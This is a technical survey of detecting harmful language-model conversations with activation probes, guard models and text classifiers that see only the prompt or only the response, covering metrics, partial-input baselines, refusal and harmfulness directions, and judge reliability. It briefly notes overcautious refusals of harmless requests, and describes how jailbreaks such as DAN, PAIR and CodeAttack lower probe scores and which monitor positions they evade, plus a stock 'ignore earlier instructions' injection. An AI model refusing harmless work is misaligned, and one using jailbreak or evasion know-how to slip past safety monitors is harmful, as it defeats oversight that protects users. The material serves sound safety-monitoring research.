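# Detecting Harmful Conversations from the Prompt Alone or the Response Alone

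## Harmful conversations, probes and classifiers that see only part of the input

A harmfulness detector scores conversations between a person and a language model by how likely they are to involve harm. Developers use the scores to block answers, send suspicious conversations to a reviewer, or count how often a model misbehaves. The prompt is the user's side of the conversation up to the point where the model begins to answer, and the response is the text the model then generates. A detector can read both or only one. Comparing a detector that reads only prompts with one that reads only responses helps show whether the scores depend on alarming vocabulary, the purpose of the request, the model's refusal, or harmful material the model produced.

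A user asks for a text message that appears to come from his neighbour's bank and requests the neighbour's password. One model replies "I can't help with that", and another writes the message. A classifier that reads only the prompt must give both conversations the same score because the prompts are identical, so it can judge the request but can only guess whether the model complied. A classifier that reads only the response can tell almost nothing from the refusal about what the model declined. The finished message is plainly designed to obtain a password, but a bank might print the same text in a fraud-awareness leaflet, and the classifier can't see the request that would show what the text was for.

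### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation or hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation holds 8,192 numbers. The model already computes these vectors to produce its next word, so reusing them takes no extra computation. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from these vectors. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to pick out conversations where a mistake could have serious consequences. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

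The standard probe is a logistic regression on a hidden state h:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the products. The constant b shifts that sum, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. When w·h + b is 2, p is 0.88; a value of 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples until p is high for harmful cases and low for the rest. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare logistic regression with a cruder way to find w, which is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other.

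An operator can turn a probe into a safeguard by picking a threshold and intervening whenever the probe's score exceeds it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this set-up for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini. The study monitors only inputs, so prompt-only monitoring is a practical design as well as an experimental one.

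A probe has to pool the scores of a conversation's many tokens into one. Last-token pooling keeps the score at the final token, mean pooling averages the scores, and maximum pooling keeps the highest. Suppose five tokens score −1, −1, 6, −1 and −1, with b at zero. Last-token pooling returns −1 (p = 0.27), mean pooling returns 0.4 (p = 0.60) and maximum pooling returns 6 (p above 0.99). Depending on the pooling rule, the same weights can therefore pass a text, mark it as doubtful or flag it. The best rule depends on the data. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, last-token probes consistently did badly, while plain averages and averages with learned weights did best. Kramár and colleagues found that learned weighting raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and they switched to variants based on the maximum, which also keep a short harmful passage from being averaged out in a long harmless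 text.

Before pooling, researchers choose which tokens the probe can use. Bajwa and Poesio call this set the detection mask. In their training data for deception, an instruction at the top tells the model to be either honest or deceptive, and a probe with access to that sentence could succeed by detecting the word "deceptive". They therefore restrict the probe to the model's answer, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in one example. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the mask also covers only the reply. For high-stakes situations, it covers the user's message in training and all speakers' text in the test conversations.

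### Text classifiers and guard models

A text classifier reads only the text, not the activations of the model it monitors. It can be as simple as a table of word counts or as large as a language model. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built one by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team had annotated. The guard model's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as the score.

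Inan and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to treat moderating prompts and moderating responses as separate tasks. They separated them because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the prompt is safe but the response is unsafe. Changing the wording of the instructions switches Llama Guard between the two tasks. When it judges a response, its input includes the conversation, which makes it an exchange classifier, meaning one that judges the response together with the prompt that led to it. A published score for "response classification" may therefore come from a system that also received the prompt.

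### Three labels for one conversation

A detector learns to predict a label, and three kinds of label are in common use. A prompt label records whether the request is harmful, regardless of how the model answers. A response label records whether the model's answer is harmful. A refusal label records whether the model declined the request (refusal) or carried it out (compliance).

| Conversation | Prompt label | Response label | Refusal label |
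|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank message, declined | harmful | harmless | refusal |
| Fake bank message, written | harmful | harmful | compliance |
| Buying a tiger, "steal one" | harmless | harmful | compliance |
| Killing a Python process, declined | harmless | harmless | refusal |
| Killing a Python process, explained | harmless | harmless | compliance |

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a more recent guard model, defines harm differently for prompts and responses. A prompt counts as harmful if it raises a potentially harmful topic or tries to draw out an unsafe answer, while a response counts as harmful if it delivers harmful information or advice. The policy also has a category, applied only to inputs, for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A prompt gets this label whether or not it succeeds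 in getting an answer.

The Python example comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which presents a guard model with separate outputs for all three labels. "Killing" a process means stopping a running program, so an overcautious refusal and a correct explanation are equally harmless, and both get the same response label. Rao and colleagues also tested harm detectors as refusal detectors, counting every safe response as a refusal and every unsafe one as compliance. They used F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Llama Guard 2, otherwise a strong detector of harmful responses, scored 64.1 on their refusal test, compared with 98.1 for GPT-4 with a prompt written for the task.

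People label refusal more consistently than harm. Three annotators judged each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in the WildGuard test set. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. Some of a detector's errors on the harm labels will therefore be on cases where people also disagree.

### Scoring a detector when harmful cases are rare

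Suppose a detector ranks 100 conversations from most to least suspicious, and the only two harmful ones come fifth and tenth. An operator who flags the top ten catches both, along with eight harmless conversations. Recall, the share of harmful cases flagged, is 2/2, or 1.0. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases flagged, is 8/98, or about 0.08. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 2/10, or 0.2. Precision also depends on how common harmful conversations are. If half of the 100 had been harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 0.92.

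AUROC and AUPRC summarise the whole ranking without fixing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With 2 harmful and 98 harmless conversations, there are 196 such pairs. The harmful conversation in fifth place outranks 94 harmless ones and the one in tenth place outranks 90, so AUROC is 184/196, or 0.94. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common estimate of it averages the precision at the rank of each harmful case. Here those precisions are 1/5 and 2/10, so the estimate is 0.20. Chance level is 0.5 for AUROC, but for AUPRC it is the share of harmful cases, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) points out. That share is 0.02 here, so an AUPRC of 0.20 is ten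 times chance, although it looks low next to the AUROC of 0.94 for the same ranking.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not inherently the better score when positive cases are rare. Many researchers have concluded that it is, because Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots for such data. The two scores weight mistakes differently. Moving the first harmful conversation from fifth place to fourth, or the second from tenth to ninth, raises AUROC by the same 1/196. AUPRC rises by 0.025 for the change near the top and by only about 0.011 for the change lower down. A team that can review only a few alarms a day therefore has reason to prefer AUPRC. When a missed case is worse than a false alarm, low-ranked mistakes matter most, and AUPRC gives those the least weight.

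Comparing AUPRC directly between prompts and responses can also be misleading, because the same set of conversations can contain many harmful prompts and few harmful responses, which gives the two values different chance levels. AUROC avoids that problem but can make a detector look better than it is when it has to run with few false alarms. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.91 AUROC on unfamiliar data, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best of them caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

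### Where partial-input testing comes from

Researchers in natural language inference tested classifiers on half of the input before anyone built a guard model. In that task, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the large SNLI dataset, crowd workers saw an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on a loading dock, the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for the sticks, and the neutral one is that she sells them to help provide for her family.

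Nobody should be able to label such hypotheses reliably without the caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave the hypothesis alone to a simple classifier that only registers which words and word pairs occur. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI, where always guessing the most common label yields 34.3%. On the more varied MultiNLI dataset, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against baselines of about 35%. The classifier could do this because the workers' wording gave clues to the label. They used "nobody" or "no" to contradict the caption, added a purpose or a cause to write a statement that the caption left open, and replaced "dog" with "animal" to write one that followed from it. Systems that read both sentences also benefited from these habits. The best of three fell from 86.5% on all of SNLI to 72.7%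 on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.

In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) proposed the test as a routine check in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and ran it on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the majority guess on six of them, reaching 69.0% on SNLI, and on one dataset it beat the best published system that used both sentences. It gained nothing on the other four, so the leak comes from particular datasets rather than the task. They trace the idea to 2017 work on choosing the right ending for a short story, in which a classifier matched the state of the art using only the style of the endings. The method remains in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which trains a hypothesis-only model to measure bias. Such a classifier is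 now called a partial-input baseline. Later critics have disputed how much a low score from one proves.

The same argument applies to safety. If one half of a conversation predicts the label, a detector may score well on whole conversations by ranking them on that half alone, so a high score does not show that it related the response to the prompt. Safety datasets contain many such shortcuts. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), no refusal of a harmful prompt is labelled harmful in WildGuardMix, WildGuard's dataset, so a classifier can learn that apologetic wording means safe. Safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe responses, so the Qwen Team had to take them from models without safety training, and a classifier might learn the style of those models along with the harm. These shortcuts can exist even when every label is correct, because the fault lies in the distribution of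 the samples, as Gururangan and colleagues say of their own data.

Dataset builders try to close such gaps. The Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "how to make a bomb" with "how to make a cake". McKenzie and colleagues discarded training samples that a classifier based on word counts could sort by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

The analogy with natural language inference does not hold for every label. There, the label always describes a relation between two sentences. A prompt label describes only the prompt, so a prompt-only classifier that predicts it well has not exploited a leak. If the same classifier predicts the response label well without seeing the response, the most likely reason is that harmful requests in that dataset mostly got harmful answers.

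## What a detector can still read when one side is removed

Deleting the prompt from a text classifier's input removes all information about the request except what the response repeats. Restricting a probe to the response tokens removes much less, because the model's activations at those tokens already contain information from the prompt. Prompt-only and response-only detection are therefore separate conditions for text classifiers and for probes, which makes four conditions in total.

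| Condition | What the detector receives | What it can contain about the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | the user's words | only what the request makes likely about the answer |
| Prompt activations | vectors at the prompt tokens | the monitored model's leaning towards refusal or compliance, but not the answer it went on to give |
| Response text | the model's words | whatever the answer repeats or implies about the request |
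| Response activations | vectors at the response tokens | potentially anything in the prompt, in processed form |

A response alone can reveal the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked Llama 3 how to "strangle" options, a financial trading strategy. The model replied that it couldn't provide information on how to strangle options. A response-only classifier gets both the topic and the alarming verb from that refusal, but would get neither from a bare "I can't help with that."

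### What follows from left-to-right attention

Most chat models generate text from left to right, and the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues write the computation at layer l as

h_t^l = h_t^(l−1) + Attn^l(x_t) + MLP^l(x_t)

Here h_t^l is the activation at token t after layer l. The attention term, Attn, adds information from tokens 1 to t, and the MLP term adds the output of a small network applied to each token separately. Before the first layer, the activation depends only on token t. Each layer then combines activations from positions 1 to t, none of which depends on a token after t, so the new activation doesn't either.

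The activations at the prompt's tokens are computed before the model picks the first word of its response, and later words don't change them. If the same model receives the fake bank request twice, refusing once and writing the message once, the prompt activations are the same in both conversations, so any prompt probe gives both the same score. On a test set that contains each prompt once with a refusal and once with an answer, a prompt probe therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for distinguishing refusals from answers.

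Some models often refuse a prompt on some attempts but not on others. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from safety-trained models with one billion parameters. On average across 12 of these models, a model refused every time on 11.6% of the prompts, never refused on 8.5%, and gave mixed results on the remaining 80% or so.

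Their figures also imply a limit on how well a prompt-only detector can predict refusals. If a refusal counts as 0 and any other answer as 1, the mean outcome is 0.491 and the variance is 0.491 × 0.509, or 0.25. Differences between prompts account for 0.122 of that, just under half. The rest comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, which a prompt-only detector cannot predict. These are small models tested on adversarial prompts, and this unpredictable share would be smaller for a model that refuses more consistently.

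Identical prompts get the same score, apart from rounding differences. When Chang and colleagues recomputed their scores in a second implementation, low-precision arithmetic changed them by up to 0.084 standard deviations.

In a longer conversation, the activations at the user's second message contain information from the model's first answer. Only the activations before that answer are unaffected by what the model wrote. The argument also depends on the architecture. Diffusion language models, the subject of *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), generate an answer over a series of denoising steps. If such a model lets prompt tokens attend to the unfinished answer, the prompt activations change as the answer is generated.

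### Taking the prompt out of response activations

The activation at any response token depends on the whole prompt, so a probe on response tokens is not a response-only test. In a typical set-up, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) has a model answer toxic prompts and averages its activations over up to 64 generated tokens, excluding the prompt tokens. The label comes from a separate classifier that scores how toxic the response is. The averaged activations still depend on the prompt, so the probe can use information about how toxic the prompt was.

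One remedy is to compare different answers to the same prompts. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over the first 32 response tokens, once for refusals and once for harmful answers obtained by disabling the model's refusal mechanism. Subtracting one average from the other cancels what the shared prompts contribute and leaves a direction for refusal in the response. The paper's direction for harmfulness in the response can still include differences between the prompts, because it is calculated by subtracting benign answers to safe prompts from harmful answers to harmful prompts.

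A stricter method, re-encoding, runs the saved response text through the model again without the prompt and applies the probe to the new activations. These contain no information about the request except what the response repeats. However, a response without a prompt is an unusual input for a chat model, and that alone may change the probe's score. Adding a neutral prompt, such as "Please write something", keeps the usual format and reveals little about the request.

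Prompt swapping, which puts a response after a prompt from another conversation, can show how much of a score comes from each side. Suppose a probe gives the finished bank message a score of 3 after the fraudulent request and 1 after a request for a fraud-awareness leaflet. It gives a refusal 0 after the fraudulent request and −2 after the leaflet request. Changing the prompt moves the score by 2 with either response, and changing the response moves it by 3 with either prompt, so this probe adds a separate contribution from each side. If it related the response to the prompt, the effect of changing one would depend on the other. Swapped pairs can be incoherent, such as a cake recipe after a question about tax, so the swap should include harmless conversations to show how much incoherence alone moves the score.

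Some controls from research on other questions also apply here. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares activations for the same statements with and without an instruction asking whether they are correct. The two versions ended in different tokens, a colon and a full stop, but changing the ending made little difference. Removing the cue "Answer" after the statement had a much larger effect and made the results closely resemble those without any instruction. If a re-encoding test changes the formatting around the response as well as the prompt, the formatting could likewise account for some of the difference in results.

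A researcher can leave the prompt in place but stop later tokens from attending to it. Blocking only the token the probe reads is not enough, because other tokens can still pass it information from the prompt. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, inserts filler, such as repeated full stops, after an image and a question, and lets the final answer cue attend only to the filler. The filler may have picked up information from the question, so a further control also stops it from attending to anything earlier. The equivalent for a response probe is to stop every response token, and any formatting tokens between the prompt and the response, from attending to the prompt.

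The opposite control holds the response text fixed and measures what the activations add to it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, in this case about a secret word. In one condition, the researchers supply a neutral reply instead of letting the other model write its own, so the wording can't contain hints. The same control for harm detection would place one fixed answer after many prompts. If a response probe's scores still vary, the differences must come from the prompts.

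### Training on one side and hiding one side

A researcher can restrict the input when training the detector, when testing it, or both. Gururangan and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on hypotheses alone, so its accuracy showed how well a classifier could learn to predict the label without the premise. Hiding one side only when testing a detector trained on whole conversations shows how much that detector depends on the hidden side.

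Removing the prompt from an existing probe's input and training a new probe on the responses alone can give opposite results on the same data. Suppose every harmful prompt in a dataset got a harmful answer and every harmless prompt got a harmless one. A probe trained on whole conversations might rely entirely on the prompt. Its AUROC would then fall to 0.5 without the prompt, although a new probe trained on the responses could reach 1.0. The drop therefore doesn't show that the responses lack the information, only that the original probe relied on the prompt.

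Hiding tokens also changes the scale of the scores. Take a conversation with 10 prompt tokens whose probe scores average 2 and 90 response tokens whose scores average −1. Mean pooling over all 100 tokens gives −0.7, which is classified as harmless at a threshold of zero. With the response hidden, the same conversation scores 2 and is flagged as harmful. Comparing AUROC avoids the fixed threshold, but the ranking can still shift if some conversations have much longer responses than others.

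Researchers also train a probe on one kind of token and apply it to another. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, trained on user messages and tested on all speakers' text. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) applies the same harmfulness probes token by token to prompts and answers, and shows the scores as heat maps. In a prompt about employment scams, the highest scores tend to fall on manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords. If the scores follow a different pattern in the answer, the cause may be the answer's content or a general difference between the activations that prompts and answers produce. Scoring harmless conversations as well would help to separate these explanations.

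### What prompt activations add to prompt text

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a text classifier gives a prompt the same score regardless of which model will answer it, even though one model may refuse and another comply. But each model computes its own activations, and these may differ before either model starts to respond.

A model's activations on a prompt contain information about its response. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) predicts the length of a response from the activation at the last prompt token. A quarter of the way through the layers, the prediction explains 88% of the variation in length for a Qwen model, 74% for a Llama model and 43% for a Mistral model. Some of this may be predictable from the prompt's text, since a user who asks for a detailed explanation will usually get a longer answer. To show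 that activations provide information beyond the text, a study has to hold the prompts fixed and compare models, or compare a probe on the activations with a text classifier trained on the same labels.

Small samples can also make a probe look better than it is. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tries to predict how a model will respond to 100 prompts that put values in conflict, using 8,192 numbers from the last prompt token. A probe of that size can fit 100 examples perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. The researchers therefore test it on prompts left out of training and repeat the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels to measure how well it would score by chance.

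Chang and colleagues tested the same jailbreak prompts on 150 models. They made these by giving 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the training examples in a different order each time, and compared how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. Failure rates for two copies of the same base model were almost perfectly correlated (0.984), but the correlation fell to 0.811 for base models trained on the same data from different random seeds. Since every model received the same prompts, a classifier that reads only the prompt cannot account for that difference.

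A refusal direction is a list of weights applied to a model's activations, like those of a probe, chosen so that a higher score goes with refusal. On each prompt, Chang and colleagues changed one model's score on its refusal direction to match that of a model from a different training run. The two models then agreed more often on which prompts to refuse, closing about half the gap between the usual agreement of two runs and that of two copies of one run. When the researchers assigned the same scores to the wrong prompts, agreement fell below its starting point. This shows that the score reflects how inclined a particular model is to refuse a particular prompt. The experiment doesn't isolate the prompt's contribution, because the edit acted on every generated token as well as the last prompt token.

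*Prefix Probing* (2025) turns this leaning into a harm score without training a probe. It takes a set of typical refusing openings and a set of agreeing ones, asks how probable the model finds each after a prompt x, and computes

s(x) = average log-probability of refusing openings − average log-probability of agreeing openings

If the averages are −0.5 and −3, the score is 2.5, which suggests that the prompt is harmful. The method assumes that the model is more inclined to refuse harmful prompts than harmless ones. An overcautious model would raise the score of the question about killing a Python process, and a jailbreak that makes the model more willing to answer would lower the score of a harmful request.

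### The template tokens between the request and the answer

Chat software places fixed formatting tokens, called template tokens, between the end of the user's text and the start of the response. In Llama 2 they are a marker that closes the instruction, and in Llama 3 they include an end-of-turn marker and a header that introduces the assistant's response. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so a text classifier cannot use them to tell conversations apart. But they come after the whole request, so the model's activations at these tokens can vary with it.

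Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that safety-trained models rely too heavily on information gathered at these tokens when deciding whether to refuse. They report the pattern in a range of models and link it to successful jailbreaks. To test how much refusal depends on the template, Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens and gave three models instructions from AdvBench, a standard set of plainly harmful requests.

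| Model | Refusals with template tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The models still refused most requests without the template, so the template can't be the only source of refusal. The drop in refusals also doesn't mean an equal rise in harmful answers, because Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and counted everything else as acceptance. When asked for a tutorial on manipulating people, for example, Llama 2 opened with a cheerful introduction to magic tricks, and this counted as acceptance.

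### Harmfulness before the template, refusal after it

Zhao and colleagues next compared the activations at the last instruction token with those at the last template token. Both come after the full request, so neither position has the advantage of having seen more of it. For each position and layer, they averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused, and did the same for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then scored each test instruction, with activation h, by

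s(h) = cos(h, refused-harmful average) − cos(h, accepted-harmless average)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If h has a cosine of 0.62 with the first average and 0.55 with the second, s(h) is 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07, and the instruction falls in the refused-harmful cluster.

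The two reference groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so instructions that the model handled correctly can't show which one the score reflects. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last instruction token, the accepted harmful instructions mostly fell with the harmful group and the refused harmless ones with the harmless group. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and instructions grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. In Llama 2 the reversal appeared only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models. These results are averages, so individual instructions can still fall on the wrong side.

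Clusters show what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering the model, which means adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. Their harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the last instruction token. Their refusal direction is the average for refused instructions minus the average for accepted ones, taken at the last template token. When Llama 3 was given harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made it refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

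Both directions can therefore cause refusal, but this doesn't show whether they are two versions of the same signal. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. By comparison, activations from refused instructions not used to compute the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

The reply-inversion task separates a model's judgement of harm from its tendency to refuse by having it report harm with an agreeing word. Zhao and colleagues took an instruction such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the right answer for a harmless instruction is "No". Steering along a direction should switch the answer to "Certainly" if it changes the model's judgement of harm, but leave it at "No" if it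 only pushes the model towards words of refusal.

On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction switched answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", as if the model now judged them harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues report consistent results on Llama 3 with a differently worded question. This is stronger evidence than the clusters, because a direction that captured only an incidental difference between the datasets would be unlikely to reverse an answer about harm.

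Zhao and colleagues steered different tokens for the two directions, which weakens the comparison between them. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all input tokens, including the template. "No" is also a correct answer to the question here, so a model that gives it has not refused. The task therefore shows only that the refusal direction favours negative words, not that it makes the model decide to refuse.

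Chang and colleagues found a more serious problem when they computed a harmfulness direction for their own one-billion-parameter models. In 71 of the 75 training runs, the identity of the instruction's final token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the harmfulness score. A word ended 84% of their harmful instructions but only 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction could separate the classes largely by how the instruction ended. Zhao and colleagues also drew harmful and harmless instructions mainly from different datasets, so their clustering result may have the same problem. The reply-inversion result is harder to explain this way. Matching the final tokens of harmful and harmless instructions in future tests would remove the doubt.

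Later work finds the separation in other models, to varying degrees. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Across five model families, Chua and colleagues found the clearest prompt-side separation in Llama and Gemma, and more overlap in Mistral and Qwen. The separation also varied with depth. In Llama 3.1, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. Zhao and colleagues call their study an existence proof, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters.

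The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each risk category in Qwen2. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. When they steered instructions about hate, harassment and violence to make the model judge them harmless, the direction from the same category succeeded every time, but the one from political campaigning succeeded in only 32% of cases. A probe at the last instruction token may therefore need training examples of every kind of harm it has to catch, while one at the last template token can rely on a signal that varies less between topics.

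### How the boundary changes a prompt probe

A probe at the last instruction token and a probe at the last template token are both prompt probes, since the model has written nothing at either point. They can perform equally well on a benchmark where the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. But based on the pattern Zhao and colleagues found, a harmful request that the model is about to mistakenly answer should tend to score high at the last instruction token and low at the last template token. The reverse should tend to hold for a harmless request that it is about to mistakenly refuse.

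Jailbreaks can affect either position. Chua and colleagues found that DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, lowered the refusal score of Llama 3.1 but left the harmfulness score high. PAIR, which rewrites the request in more innocent terms, lowered the harmfulness score instead. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, lowered both. So a probe after the template would be more likely to miss DAN prompts, and a probe before it would be more likely to miss PAIR prompts.

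The later position suits some labels better than others. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses the final prompt token to predict how often a model will show a trained behaviour, so the model's own tendency is the right thing to measure. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses the last token before generation to detect harmful intent, on the grounds that this token best predicts what the model will do next. When the label describes the prompt, that is also a reason for caution, because the detector may be scoring the model's upcoming refusal rather than the harmfulness of the prompt.

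Moving the template tokens to the response side creates the reverse problem. A "response probe" that includes them can detect from them that the model is leaning towards refusal, before the response begins. Mean pooling over 5 template tokens and 45 response tokens gives the template a tenth of the weight, while under maximum pooling a single template token can determine the whole score.

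## Prompt labels and response labels measure different things

A prompt detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on prompt labels isn't necessarily better than a response detector with 0.90 on response labels, because the first score measures detection of harmful requests and the second measures detection of harmful answers. We can compare how much the prompt and the response reveal only if both detectors predict the same label. If that is the response label, the prompt detector has to predict whether an answer that the model hasn't written yet will be harmful. How well it can do so depends on how often harmful requests get harmful answers.

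### Most malicious prompts got safe answers

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues gave the same 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt kept its label from its source dataset, malicious or benign. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled each response by whether it complied with a malicious intent. The judge gave no clear label for 56 responses, which left 41,944 prompt-response pairs.

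About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 1,535 responses, or 3.66%, were harmful. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs. Cohen's κ corrects such a figure for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the labels were unrelated, they would both be positive on 0.53 × 0.037 of the pairs and both negative on 0.47 × 0.963, so chance agreement is about 0.47. κ is 0.06, which means the labels agree barely more often than they would by chance.

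Given these totals, the two labels agree almost as often as they could. If every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt, agreement would have been 50.7%, the sum of the 47% of prompts labeled benign and the 3.7% of responses labeled harmful. Nearly all the disagreement therefore comes from malicious prompts with safe responses, and harmful responses to benign prompts are very rare in this corpus. Using the prompt label to predict harmful responses would catch almost all of them, but at least 93% of the alarms would be false.

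Part of the gap comes from what "malicious" means. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts are from AdvBench, where the label marks a harmful instruction. The other 2,658 are from two collections of prompt injections, which are texts written to override a system's instructions. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions and write a poem is an injection, but the poem would harm nobody. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the two meanings differ, but they don't break the agreement down by source. The 50.46% therefore combines harmful requests that the models handled safely with injections that may not have contained a harmful request.

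How often prompt and response labels disagree also depends on which model answers. *SafeTune* (2026) tests four small models on 137 prompts, all written to lead to harm. Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful responses to 102 (74.5%) and Deepseek-R1 1.5B to 8 (5.8%). Since every prompt is harmful, these percentages are also how often the prompt and response labels agree. A prompt detector evaluated on response labels could look good on the first model's conversations and nearly useless on the second's, even though the detector and prompts are the same.

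### The response label depends on who assigns it

Mishra and colleagues checked their judge on 1,050 pairs, 150 from each model. Two people labelled all of them.

| Labels compared | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator and second annotator | 92.57% | 0.66 |
| First annotator and Gemini | 95.43% | 0.83 |
| Second annotator and Gemini | 92.57% | 0.67 |
| Prompt label and Gemini | 62.76% | 0.27 |
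| Prompt label and first annotator | 61.05% | 0.24 |
| Prompt label and second annotator | 57.43% | 0.17 |

The prompt label matches all three sets of response labels poorly, so the gap isn't specific to the judge's labels. The gap is smaller in the audit sample than in the whole corpus, at least partly because the sample has a higher share of harmful responses. Gemini labelled 163 of the 1,050 responses (15.5%) as harmful, compared with 3.66% in the whole corpus.

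The judge agreed with each annotator on over 92% of the labels, but the judge and the second annotator often disagreed about which responses were harmful. The judge marked 163 responses as harmful, the first annotator 161, and the second only 103. These totals and the agreement rate imply that the second annotator rejected 69 of the judge's harmful labels and added 9 others. If the second annotator is right, a detector that reproduces the judge's labels perfectly has a precision of about 0.58 on this sample.

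Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the labels. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gives one judge model 12 versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, the judge labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. For the six models tested, most of the variation came from versions that differed only in surface phrasing.

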